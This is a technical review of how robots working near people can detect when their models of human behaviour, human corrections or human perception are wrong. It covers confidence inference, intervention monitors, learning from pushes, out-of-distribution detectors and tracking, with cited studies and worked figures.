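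A safety monitor uses the result. A standard monitor calculates the set of situations in which the robot could no longer be sure of avoiding a collision if the human driver did the worst thing physically possible, and it takes over the controls when the robot reaches the edge of that set. Tian and colleagues shrink the set by ignoring courses of action that the model gives a probability of 0.001 or less. When β is low, the model gives all courses of action about the same probability, so the monitor ignores none of them and guards against the worst case again.

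Bajcsy points out that this works only if the cut-off is smaller than one divided by the number of sampled courses of action the software compares. With 2,000 samples and a cut-off of 0.001, equal probabilities would be 0.0005 each, so the monitor would discard every course of action when it should keep them all.

In simulation, they counted the average number of time steps for which the monitor took over, across 20 encounters for each kind of driver.

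| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, with β | Motorway, worst case | Motorway, with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. The monitor with β intervened far less often than the worst-case monitor when the driver behaved as modelled, but almost as often when the driver was distracted. Twenty encounters without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because even with a true collision rate of 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 20 encounters.

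Two further tests separated the effects of the game and β. In the first, the robot used the game without β, so it trusted the model completely, and 25% of encounters with the distracted driver ended in a collision. The second kept β but replaced the game with a simpler model, which predicted that drivers would ignore the robot. Every courteous driver therefore lowered the robot's confidence in the model. There were no collisions, but the monitor took over for 24.7 time steps in the roundabout, slightly longer than the worst-case monitor did. The confidence check kept the poor model from causing collisions, but it couldn't make the model useful enough to reduce takeovers.

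Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the size of each monitor's unsafe set with the smallest set that would have covered what the other driver did over the next two seconds. The monitor that used β produced sets closer to that minimum than the worst-case monitor did, and it flagged fewer encounters as unsafe. It still flagged some that the drivers had handled on their own. Although the method was less cautious than the worst case, the replay can't show that it would prevent accidents, because the recorded cars could not respond to the monitor's interventions. The method also assumes that the robot always senses both cars accurately.

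### Where a single number falls short

A puddle, an unknown destination, a phone call and a faulty camera can all produce the same low β, so the robot cannot tell from β alone what is wrong. The cause hardly matters for the next second or two, because the robot should leave more room in every case. Over a whole shift, though, an unidentified cause can slow the robot repeatedly. If workers visit the tool rack 50 times a day, β will drop and the robot will slow down each time until someone adds the rack to the model. The builder could find out what to add by logging where β drops.

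The estimate also lags behind the person's movement. Bajcsy calculated the shortest time in which a robot could learn that someone was following none of its modelled goals. On the floor plan of a bookshop, with equal starting probabilities, this time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds depending on where the person started. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.4 to 4.4 metres in that time. A faster processor shortens the calculation, but the robot must still wait for the person to do something informative. It therefore needs enough clearance to avoid a collision while its confidence in the model is still too high.

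Sampling more often does not solve this either, because the update treats every observation as an independent decision by the person. At 30 observations a second, a sidestep lasting half a second counts as 15 pieces of evidence, although the person decided to step aside only once. The robot will react quickly, but it may lose nearly all its confidence in the model because of one harmless sidestep.

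A more serious objection is that β near zero describes someone who moves at random, while a person whose movements the model fails to predict usually has a purpose. Random movement doesn't get far, because steps in different directions cancel out. Suppose the worker walks four metres straight to the unknown tool rack. With one-metre steps in four equally likely directions, the forecast probability of this walk is 0.4%. With half-metre steps, it is 0.0015%. A planner that accepts collision probabilities up to 1% would treat the space in front of the rack as free, even though its confidence in the model is at its lowest. This may be why the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people walking around the spill than the one that inferred β.

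Fisac and colleagues limit such risks by having the robot replan frequently. As the worker approaches the rack, each new forecast starts from the worker's latest position and gives more weight to the space just ahead. This helps if the robot can still stop or turn away in time, which depends on its braking distance.

A stronger response is to stop weighting the person's possible moves by probability. A forward reachable set contains every place a person could physically get to in a given time, whatever they intend. For someone who walks at 1 metre per second, the set after 3 seconds is a circle with a radius of 3 metres and an area of 28 square metres. The tool rack is inside the circle as soon as the worker could reach it. But the circle soon covers the whole room. In one of Bajcsy's examples, the robot had to leave the area to stay outside the circle.

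Bajcsy also describes a compromise in which the robot uses the human model only to rule out very unlikely moves and treats all others as possible. In the earlier example, a 2% cut-off would have excluded only the step back (1.5%) before the person stepped left. After that step, all four moves are above the cut-off, so the robot has to allow for any of them. A straight walk to the side remains possible at every stage, however small the product of its step probabilities. A model that is confident and wrong can still rule out the move that the person then makes.

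### When the tracker is at fault

The robot calculates a person's moves from changes in their measured position, so errors in the position look like odd behaviour. Suppose the camera delivers 30 positions a second, each with an independent error of 3 centimetres along each axis. The velocity calculated from two consecutive positions then has an error of about 1.3 metres per second, which is more than a slow walking speed of 1 metre per second. A person walking in a straight line would seem to change direction at random, and β would fall. Averaging over more frames reduces the noise but adds delay.

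This kind of error at least makes the robot more careful, but a tracker can also make people look too predictable. If it loses sight of a worker and fills the gap by assuming the worker keeps walking in the same direction, the invented positions fit the model very well, so β rises even though the robot can't see the worker. A constant offset doesn't affect β, because a track shifted by 12 centimetres contains the same steps. The robot therefore needs a separate check of its perception before it can interpret either a high or a low β. Bajcsy notes that an extra margin proportional to the position uncertainty can absorb such errors if the robot knows how large they are.

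### Predictors without a confidence parameter

Many newer robots predict movement with neural networks trained on recorded paths. These networks have no β to infer, and their own uncertainty estimates are a poor substitute. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes failures in traffic where accuracy has collapsed but the predicted paths still look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise.

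One alternative is to wait and measure how wrong the forecasts were, and a simple way to do this is with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose a network's forecasts for one second ahead usually miss by 10 centimetres. The monitor subtracts an allowance of 20 centimetres from each new error, adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 50. A single miss of 60 centimetres adds 40 and causes no alarm. If the errors rise to 40 centimetres and stay there, each adds 20 to the total, and the third bad forecast triggers the alarm. With two forecasts a second, the robot makes the third bad forecast one second after the first and has to wait another second to measure its error, so the alarm comes two seconds after the first bad forecast.

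Fixed settings work poorly when the normal error varies. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the errors of traffic predictors often fall into a low-error mode and a high-error mode, depending on the driving situation. Their version of CUSUM identifies the current mode and adjusts the alarm threshold to it, which reduced false alarms and detection delays on large driving datasets. The 2026 method models the switching between error levels as a hidden Markov process, in which an unobserved state determines the typical error. It can be used without knowing in advance what a failure will look like, and it has mathematical guarantees on the delay and the false-alarm rate.

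Such monitors detect errors that are unusual for the situation, but a robot near people also needs to detect errors that are too large to tolerate. If a predictor is regularly off by 40 centimetres when two workers share a bench, an adaptive threshold may treat errors of that size as normal for that situation. The robot would also need a fixed limit derived from its safety distance.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) proposes a way to score trained trajectory predictors without changing them. It calculates a forecasting loss and takes its gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the network's parameters if training continued. Unfamiliar situations produce gradients of a different size from familiar ones, so the size can serve as a warning. Because the loss needs no labels, the score should be available without waiting to see where the person goes, which would remove the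 main source of delay in error monitoring. The experiments used driving scenes.

*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) uses a network that predicts a user's next action so that a robot can assist with everyday tasks. The network's raw confidence often did not match how often it was right. Calibration after training reduced the mismatch by about a factor of ten without changing the accuracy. The robot then helps only if the calibrated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise does nothing. This works for actions on the network's list and users who resemble those in the calibration data. An action missing from the list causes the same problem as the tool rack did for the robot with two bins.

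Holding back is also a safe default for a device that has not started to help, but a robot arm already moving past a worker's hand must respond when its confidence drops, and even stopping takes time and distance. None of the three monitors for trajectory predictors has a published test on people working beside a robot arm. People's movements in that setting are shorter and faster than those of cars, so a warning that takes two seconds would usually come too late.

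## Noticing when a person's correction fits no goal the robot knows

A robot also needs a model of people to learn from them how to do its own task. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, and its owner pushes the arm down because she wants the cup kept near the tabletop. The robot has to infer from the push what to do differently. Bobu and colleagues start from a version of this case in which the robot cannot take distance from the table into account.

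Such a robot scores its planned motions with a handful of features, which are measurable properties such as smoothness or closeness to a laptop. The cost of a motion x is

C_θ(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + …

where each Φ is a feature added up along the motion. The list of weights θ is the robot's objective. The robot plans the motion with the lowest cost, and it learns by changing the weights.

### How a standard learner misreads a push

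A standard learner bends its planned path in the direction of the push and takes the result as the motion the person wanted. It then compares the features of the bent path x_D with those of the planned path x_R and adjusts the weights:

θ_new = θ − α(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

Here α is the step size. If the bent path has more of some penalised feature, the person presumably minds that feature less than the robot thought, so the update lowers that feature's weight.

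This works when the person pushed because of a feature on the list. If the table is missing from the list, the robot attributes the push to whichever listed features changed. Suppose pushing the cup down also brings it slightly closer to the laptop, which raises the laptop feature by 0.2. With α = 1, each such push lowers the weight on avoiding the laptop by 0.2, so five pushes take it from 1.0 to zero. The robot then no longer avoids carrying coffee over the laptop, and it still hasn't learned to keep the cup low.

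### Inferring the objective and the confidence together

The remedy reuses the noisily rational model, replacing destinations with objectives and a short route with low cost C_θ. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) and updates it after each human input with the same rule as before. Bobu and colleagues call β situational confidence. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot treats the input as not understood. At β = 0 all inputs are equally probable under every objective, so the input doesn't change the belief about θ. A learner with a fixed high β has to favour whichever objective on its list fits the input least badly, as the robot with two parts bins did.

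β is meaningful only if the weight vector θ has a fixed length. Otherwise the robot could double every weight, halve β and get the same predictions.

When a person demonstrates a complete task by guiding the arm through it, the robot can do the calculation afterwards. The researchers used 19 combinations of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sample motions to represent all those a person could have demonstrated.

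### A shortcut for pushes during motion

A push leaves no time for this, so they estimate β first and θ afterwards. The robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push u_H, and compares the two:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

k is the number of joints and λ sets how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the smallest sufficient push has a size of 3 newton metres. If the person used 3.2, nearly all the effort went into changing a known feature, and β̂ is 2.8. If the person used 5, much of the effort went into something the robot has no feature for, and β̂ is 0.22.

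The robot uses β̂ and the change in the features to estimate the probability that the push concerned a known feature, based on recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then multiplies the standard update by this probability. At 10%, the push in the example would lower the laptop weight by 0.02 instead of 0.2.

### Tests with demonstrations

Twelve people guided a seven-joint arm, which held a coffee cup, from a shelf past a laptop to just above a table. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and closeness to the laptop.

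| What people tried to show | Known feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high confidence that people wanted to avoid the laptop |
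| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

The third case is a missed detection. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a known feature explained them well. In the fourth case, people had trouble demonstrating a feature the robot did know. The lowest-cost motion lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually, which the robot interpreted as noise. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing or that the model of how people demonstrate is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish between the two.

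### Tests with pushes

Twelve more people each gave the moving arm a single push to correct its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). This is a difference between averages, so a builder can't tell from it how many pushes the robot would misjudge at a given threshold.

The main study compared learning with a fixed β and with an estimated one. Another 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The researchers showed participants the faulty motion and the desired one, so that everyone taught the same thing, and asked them to undo any unwanted side effects.

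They measured regret, defined as the difference in features between the robot's motion and the ideal one. They also measured the total distance the weights travelled during learning, which is long if the weights swing back and forth. When the feature was missing, estimating β lowered both the regret (p = 0.001) and the distance travelled (p = 0.0025). When the robot knew the feature, estimating β did not significantly change either measure, so the extra caution did no detectable harm.

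Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046, although the reported degrees of freedom would give about 0.02). They did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

### Ignoring, asking or learning something new

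Once the robot detects that it doesn't understand a correction, it can discard the correction, stop and ask, or learn the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan, 2020) proposes that the robot ask for data about the missing feature rather than more demonstrations of the whole task.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) develops this into a procedure that starts when β̂ falls below a threshold. The person gives the robot several feature traces. To teach it about the laptop, she places the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe, then repeats this in other directions. Each position in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 31 positions, the average length in the paper's experiments, therefore gives 465 comparisons,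 and a small neural network learns the feature from them. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it could not explain.

An expert needed about four traces to teach a simple feature such as distance from the laptop. In a study with 12 users, who gave ten traces per feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, the learned features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When one feature was missing, these user-taught features led to better objectives than a neural network trained on expert demonstrations from the real arm. That advantage disappeared when the users' features had to replace the whole list. The users were also told which feature to teach, whereas someone who pushes an arm away may not be able to name what bothered them or demonstrate it in ten traces.

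Teaching the robot missing features also takes effort. In a comparison with this method, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) allotted ten feature demonstrations to each missing feature, so a robot that lacked three would need 30 before it could start learning the task.

Correcting the robot with a sentence takes less effort. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), gives a language model the robot's feature list and a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model judges whether the list covers the correction. If it doesn't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. The model can also widen a feature, such as from laptops to all electronics, and remove features it judges irrelevant.

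FLEX scored at least 0.91 in seven simulated navigation problems, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when one was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly higher than two alternatives at understanding their intent. The researchers did not use the real arm in this study because some of the alternatives made it move erratically.

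FLEX handles widely shared preferences well but personal or counterintuitive ones badly. The experiments used GPT-4o, and a newer language model might write better code, but it would still have no information about one worker's sore shoulder. Letting a language model remove features is also risky if one of them is distance from people, so a builder should keep safety constraints off the list that the model can edit.

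Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but the person didn't pay attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, the learned objective improved by 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned before asking. The gain is small, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the effect of naming a wrong one. The method also chooses from a list of known features, so it would not help with something missing from the list, such as a table.

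### When almost any push has an explanation

The longer the robot's list of features, the easier it is to mistake misspecification for noise. Bobu and colleagues raise this objection to their own idea of situational confidence, and it also applies to the alternative of giving the robot a long list from the start.

The more features a robot has, the more likely a push is to match one of them by accident. A push on a seven-joint arm is a list of seven torques, and each feature responds most strongly to pushes in one direction. If a push and a feature's direction are unrelated, there is about a 5% chance that the feature accounts for more than half of the push, measured by its squared size. With three unrelated features, the chance that at least one does so is 14%, and with 20 it is 64%. The researchers compute β̂ for each feature separately, so an accidental match would look like a correction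 the robot understands well. Fitting all the features together would be worse, because seven independent features can reproduce any push on seven joints exactly.

More input helps if it is varied. With 20 features, two unrelated pushes have only about a 5% chance of being mostly explained by the same one. But two pushes made for the same reason, with the laptop and the person in the same places, point the same way, so a wrong feature that fits one also fits the other. In the demonstration study, the starting position alone determined whether avoiding the person's body could be mistaken for avoiding the laptop.

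The person could also change the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes moving an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the moved object can explain the correction. This removes the ambiguity, but the person needs time to rearrange the scene.

### A push that was a warning

Suppose a worker shoves the arm aside because a colleague's hand is behind a carton in the arm's path. The robot has no feature for hidden hands, so β̂ is low and its objective doesn't change. The arm gives way while the worker pushes, then returns to its planned path. If the shove moved the arm 10 centimetres and it returns at 0.4 metres per second, it is back in a quarter of a second.

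Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person should stop and ask about a correction it can't explain. They suggest that an assistive robot working close to someone may instead discard the correction and carry on. This protects the robot's objective, but it is dangerous if the correction was a warning.

Their formula for β̂ makes this worse. If the features change in proportion to the push, doubling its force in the same direction quadruples both squared terms, so β̂ falls to a quarter of its value. For the push with β̂ = 0.22, it would fall to 0.055. The robot therefore treats an urgent shove as less well understood than a gentle one in the same direction. In their implementation, the robot also didn't register further pushes until it had finished updating its plan, so it could miss a second shove.

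A builder can avoid this by separating what the robot learns from what it does next. Low confidence justifies leaving the weights alone, but not resuming the motion. High confidence doesn't justify resuming either, because a push meant as a warning can happen to fit a known feature. If the worker presses the arm down to keep it away from someone's face, a robot that tracks distance from the table will learn to carry cups lower and continue. The robot should therefore decide whether to pause based on the push itself, whatever the value of β̂.

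Pausing after every push slows the robot down, since many pushes will be ordinary corrections or accidental bumps. If one push in 50 is a warning and each pause lasts 10 seconds, the robot spends a little over eight minutes paused for each warning. The real proportion is unknown, because participants in these studies were never asked to push the robot away from a danger.

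## Finding out when the robot's view of a person is unreliable

A robot can check its model of a person, or learn from a person's push, only if it knows where the person's body is. Camera software almost always outputs an estimate, and a wrist position that is 12 centimetres off has the same format as a correct one. Builders can use five main signals to tell the two apart. The easiest to get comes from the network that estimates the position. The others need repeated calculations, stored training data, a second view or a second network.

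### The error a network expects

A network can output a covariance with each joint position, as a prediction of its own error. For a single coordinate, training minimises

r²/σ² + log σ²

where r is the actual error on a training image and σ² is the variance the network predicted for it. A large σ² makes the first term small but the second large, and the sum is lowest at σ² = r². The network can't know r in advance, so it learns the typical squared error for images of that kind. A blurred or half-hidden wrist then gets a large variance.

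The extra outputs take almost no time to compute. But the network learns to predict its errors only from the training images, so the variance is unreliable for a posture or a coat that those images lack. For this reason, Thumm and colleagues added a separate OOD detector to their camera-based robot cell. The variance also can't reveal a consistent mistake in the training labels. If the annotators always marked the wrist 3 centimetres too close to the elbow, the network would reproduce the offset and still predict a small error.

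### How KNOWN splits the uncertainty

KNOWN, the body-reconstruction network that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Body Knowledge and Uncertainty Modeling for Monocular 3D Human Body Reconstruction*, also measures how much the plausible bodies differ. From an image X, it predicts a probability distribution over body poses and shapes, Y, instead of a single body. It then calculates where the joints of each body would appear in the image, and predicts the noise around those points. The law of total variance adds the two:

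Cov[p | X] = Σ(X) + Cov_Y[π(Y)]

Here p is a joint's position in the image, and π(Y) is where that joint would appear if the person had body Y. Σ(X) is the observation noise, which would remain even if the robot knew the body exactly. KNOWN reports this noise as aleatoric uncertainty. The other term is how much π(Y) varies across plausible bodies, which KNOWN reports as epistemic uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 5 pixels for the noise and 12 pixels for the variation across bodies, the total is 13 pixels, because the variances add (25 + 144 = 169).

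The spread has no simple formula, so KNOWN draws sample bodies and computes their covariance. The image network runs once, and only the body model and the projection run for every sample. Zhang and Cui report a total time of 11.6 milliseconds per frame, which would add about 3 centimetres to the protective separation distance at the speeds used earlier.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used the epistemic term to improve the network, by training it further with extra weight on images where that term was high. They counted an image as unfamiliar if its epistemic uncertainty was higher than that of 90% of the training images. The extra training reduced the error on unfamiliar images from 81.3 to 70.3 millimetres, and the error over all images from 58.1 to 55.9. The error on unfamiliar images went from 40% above the average to 26% above it, so the epistemic term became less useful for telling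 good estimates from bad ones.

These figures leave out errors in the person's position, which matter a great deal to a robot. The researchers aligned each estimated body with the true one before measuring, so a body with the right posture in the wrong place would still score well. KNOWN doesn't estimate how far away the person is, so a depth sensor has to supply that distance. The split above also applies to positions in the image, where a hand moving straight towards the camera hardly moves. A robot should instead use a three-dimensional covariance for each joint, calculated from the same sample bodies.

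The labels can also mislead. A forearm hidden behind a carton raises the "epistemic" term because many bodies fit the image, although more training data would not reveal the arm. In the published examples, both terms were large at hidden limbs. The epistemic term comes from the distribution the network predicts, not from uncertainty about the network's own weights. If the network assigns high probability to the wrong body, both terms can be small.

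Zhang and Cui propose coupling KNOWN to PhysMoP, a network that predicts movement using the equations of mechanics. The predictor would start from many sampled bodies, and it would rely less on recent velocities and accelerations when the epistemic term is high. They report no new experiments, so we don't yet know whether the signal would improve forecasts on a robot.

### Comparing several networks

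A more general method is to train several networks for the same task and compare their answers. The robot has some reason to trust an estimate of a wrist's position if five networks agree to within a centimetre, but none if their answers scatter over 15 centimetres. In their survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) note that such ensembles have repeatedly performed well in comparisons of uncertainty methods.

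Five networks as fast as KNOWN would take 58 milliseconds if they ran one after another. The extra 46 milliseconds would increase the separation distance by 12 centimetres, which could cancel the benefit. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but need about five times the hardware.

Dropout needs only one trained network. The software runs the network several times, switching off random neurons each time, and measures how much the output changes. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) used 20 runs for each image patch. A full image had 1,274 overlapping patches, which makes 25,480 runs.

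Both methods miss errors that all the answers share. If the training images contain hardly any kneeling people, all five networks may output the same wrong posture.

### Distance from the training data

A novelty monitor measures how far an input is from the training data, without using the network's answer. It usually compares internal features that a network computes from the input, not the raw pixels. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested such a monitor on a detector that finds road users in LiDAR scans, which are distance measurements made with a laser. The monitor computed the mean squared distance to the 50 nearest training scans on which the detector had missed nothing. Storing 3,200 numbers for each of about 19,500 scans takes roughly 250 megabytes, and a simple search compares each new scan with all of them.

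Given one scan with a missed object and one without, this distance was larger for the scan with the miss 61.7% of the time, while guessing would pick the right scan 50% of the time.

Novelty monitors miss errors on inputs that look ordinary. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three of them on everyday photographs, in which a standard detector found 64.3% of the people. After each monitor had rejected some of the images, the detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the rest. The monitors made so little difference because a small or half-hidden person doesn't make a photograph unusual. They helped more on sketches, which are more unusual, where the best monitor raised the share of people found from 24.9% to 34.1%.

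### Comparing cameras and frames

With two cameras, the software can find a wrist in one image, calculate where it should appear in the other, and compare that position with what it detected there. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that used this check to find objects a detector had missed in one of two views. It could also reveal the knocked camera mount, because the knock shifts positions in only one view.

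Some comparisons are also possible with a single camera. A network should give mirrored answers for an image and its mirror image, and Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which the mismatch between the two correlated strongly with the true error in locating parts of objects. This check requires running the network twice. Another monitor in their survey scores how well a reconstructed body lines up with the person in the image. It can't detect every error in distance, because a larger body farther away can line up just as well.

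A robot can check its estimate of a person's position by calculating how fast the person would have had to move between frames. If the estimated position of a wrist jumps 30 centimetres between frames 40 milliseconds apart, the wrist would have to be moving at 7.5 metres per second, which is implausible in assembly work. The robot can't detect the jump until the next frame arrives, and this check misses errors that stay the same from frame to frame. Two cameras can also give the same wrong position if a carton blocks both views and the same network estimates where the hidden arm is.

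### Training a network to predict failures

Researchers can also collect examples of the perception system's mistakes and train a separate network to recognise the conditions that cause them. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues tested this on a real drone in *Introspective Perception* (2016). The drone flew through dense forest at 1.5 metres per second, estimated depth with a single camera and chose among 78 short flight paths. During training flights, the researchers used a stereo camera as the reference. For each image, they calculated what share of the paths the single-camera system had correctly labelled as clear or blocked.

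A network learned from 50,000 such images to predict unreliable labels, using only the image and the apparent motion between frames. When its score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved without turning for up to three seconds to get better images, then resumed its flight. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to prevent a crash, clearly further than without the predictor. The predictor also identified bad depth estimates better than the depth system's own variance did, and it could give a warning before the depth calculation had finished.

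At 1.5 metres per second, the drone covers 1,000 metres in 11 minutes, so an average of 1,000 metres between prevented crashes means about five an hour. Collaborative robots commonly have to stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours. The drone was also on a tether, and the tests involved trees, not people.

Rabiee and Biswas trained a network to predict where in an image a robot would make a mistake, and what kind. Their wheeled robot detected obstacles with two cameras, and a depth sensor provided the correct answers for training. The data came from 1.4 kilometres of driving and included 120,000 frames and about 6 million image patches. For each patch, the network predicted whether the robot would correctly find an obstacle, correctly find none, miss one or report one that wasn't there. Its predictions were right about 90% of the time, and more than 96% of the time after the researchers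 discarded the 30% of patches with the most uncertain predictions.

The study evaluated the predictions on recorded data and left their use in navigation to future work. A robot can't discard 30% of what is in front of it, so it would have to treat those patches as unreliable. The method also has a blind spot wherever the reference sensor fails. If neither the cameras nor the depth sensor can detect a glass door, the training label marks the way as clear.

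Zimmermann and colleagues apply the idea to people the detector misses. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and warns when the two don't match. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers. Unrelated lists of that length are almost never similar, so an input on which both networks fail should also trigger a warning. They set the threshold to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On the accepted photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% without the monitor.

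That removed more than half of the misses, but the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in images the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, two of the three novelty monitors did better than this one. The system has to run two large networks on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues didn't measure the delay or test the monitor on a robot.

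### Unfamiliar doesn't mean dangerous

Sinha and colleagues argue that how much unfamiliar input matters depends on its effect on the whole robot. In one of their examples, a delivery drone fails to detect a distant bird of a species missing from its training data, which is far less likely to cause a collision than failing to detect a nearby tree. An alarm would correctly flag the bird as unfamiliar but would not make the drone safer. At a workbench, an unfamiliar coat might double the error in the robot's estimate of a person's wrist position from 2 to 4 centimetres, but the robot can carry on if it is 2 metres away. A 12-centimetre error is dangerous if the gripper is passing 15 centimetres from the hand, even if the person's sleeve is familiar.

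The robot therefore doesn't need a novelty alarm to be safe in the coat case, and in the sleeve case an alarm wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't sound. Even when an alarm does sound, the robot needs a safe response. A drone that lands whenever its detector becomes unreliable might land on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues conclude that builders should design the monitor, the planner and the fallback together. *RESCUE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with learned robot policies, and recommends evaluating monitors together with the interventions they trigger, not only on how well they predict failures.

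The argument of Sinha and colleagues is hard to put into practice because data on the consequences are scarce. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a follow-up to the obstacle-detection work, notes that serious navigation failures are too rare for a network to learn them directly from images. Its method instead learns to recognise sources of perception error and uses them to estimate the risk of a planned path.

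Novelty alarms still have one advantage over failure predictors, in that they don't need examples of the failure. A robot can sensibly use them to decide when to trust its other signals less. When a worker arrives in an unfamiliar coat, for example, the robot can assume a larger error in the worker's estimated position and then check whether it still has enough room. The size of that increase has to be calibrated.

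### When the robot doesn't detect the person at all

A covariance describes the uncertainty around an estimated position. If the detector misses a worker, the robot has no position estimate for them and therefore no covariance. KNOWN works on an image cropped to a person's body, so it would never run for this worker. The robot also can't learn about the missed worker from its confidence scores for the people it did detect.

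In driving, collisions more often involve objects the planner detected than objects it missed. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes between 10.6% and 20.7% of four planners' collisions to undetected objects, and most of the rest to detected ones. But a learned monitor had more difficulty predicting collisions with undetected objects at a low false-alarm rate.

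Yatbaz and colleagues built TRIM specifically to catch missed objects. It summarises the detector's internal activity over four scans, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector is missing any road user in a corridor ahead of the car. Given one scan with a miss and one without, TRIM ranked them correctly 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a version that used a single scan. Ranking by the detector's own confidence was correct only 43.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because scans with misses tend to contain more objects, and therefore have higher top scores.

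The monitor's final network runs in 0.159 milliseconds, and summarising the activity adds less than a millisecond. The monitor's main drawback is false alarms. The last two columns of this table are derived from the number of test scans with a miss, 918 of 6,019.

| Misses that trigger an alarm | False-alarm rate on scans without a miss | Share of all scans with an alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
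|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 78% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 80% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 82% |

If the monitor is set to catch 95% of the misses, a robot that stopped at every alarm would stand still about four fifths of the time. Because 85% of alarms raised at random moments would be false, the monitor adds very little at that setting. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a supplement to other evidence.

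**Keeping track of expected people.** A robot that saw a worker a moment ago can assume the worker is still nearby. A tracker stores each person's last position and predicts the next one when a detection is missing. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

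A detector's misses are not independent, as Sinha and colleagues stress for errors caused by changed conditions. If the detector can't recognise a kneeling worker, it will miss the worker in every frame, and the track will disappear after nine misses, which take 0.36 seconds at 25 frames a second. If the detector missed a person in 10% of frames and each miss were independent, a given run of nine would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once in 11,000 hours.

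Dropping a track also causes trouble when the object reappears. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), attacks made the vehicle ahead vanish from a car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The car collided in 27.3% of the motorway runs. In the earlier separation example, the same delay would add almost 1.6 metres to the robot's required distance.

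A robot near people should therefore delete a track only when it has seen the person leave or has checked every place the person could have reached. Until then, it should stay out of the person's forward reachable set, except for floor it can see is empty. It should also stop updating β during the gap, so that filled-in positions don't raise it. Tracking doesn't protect a person whom the robot has never detected.

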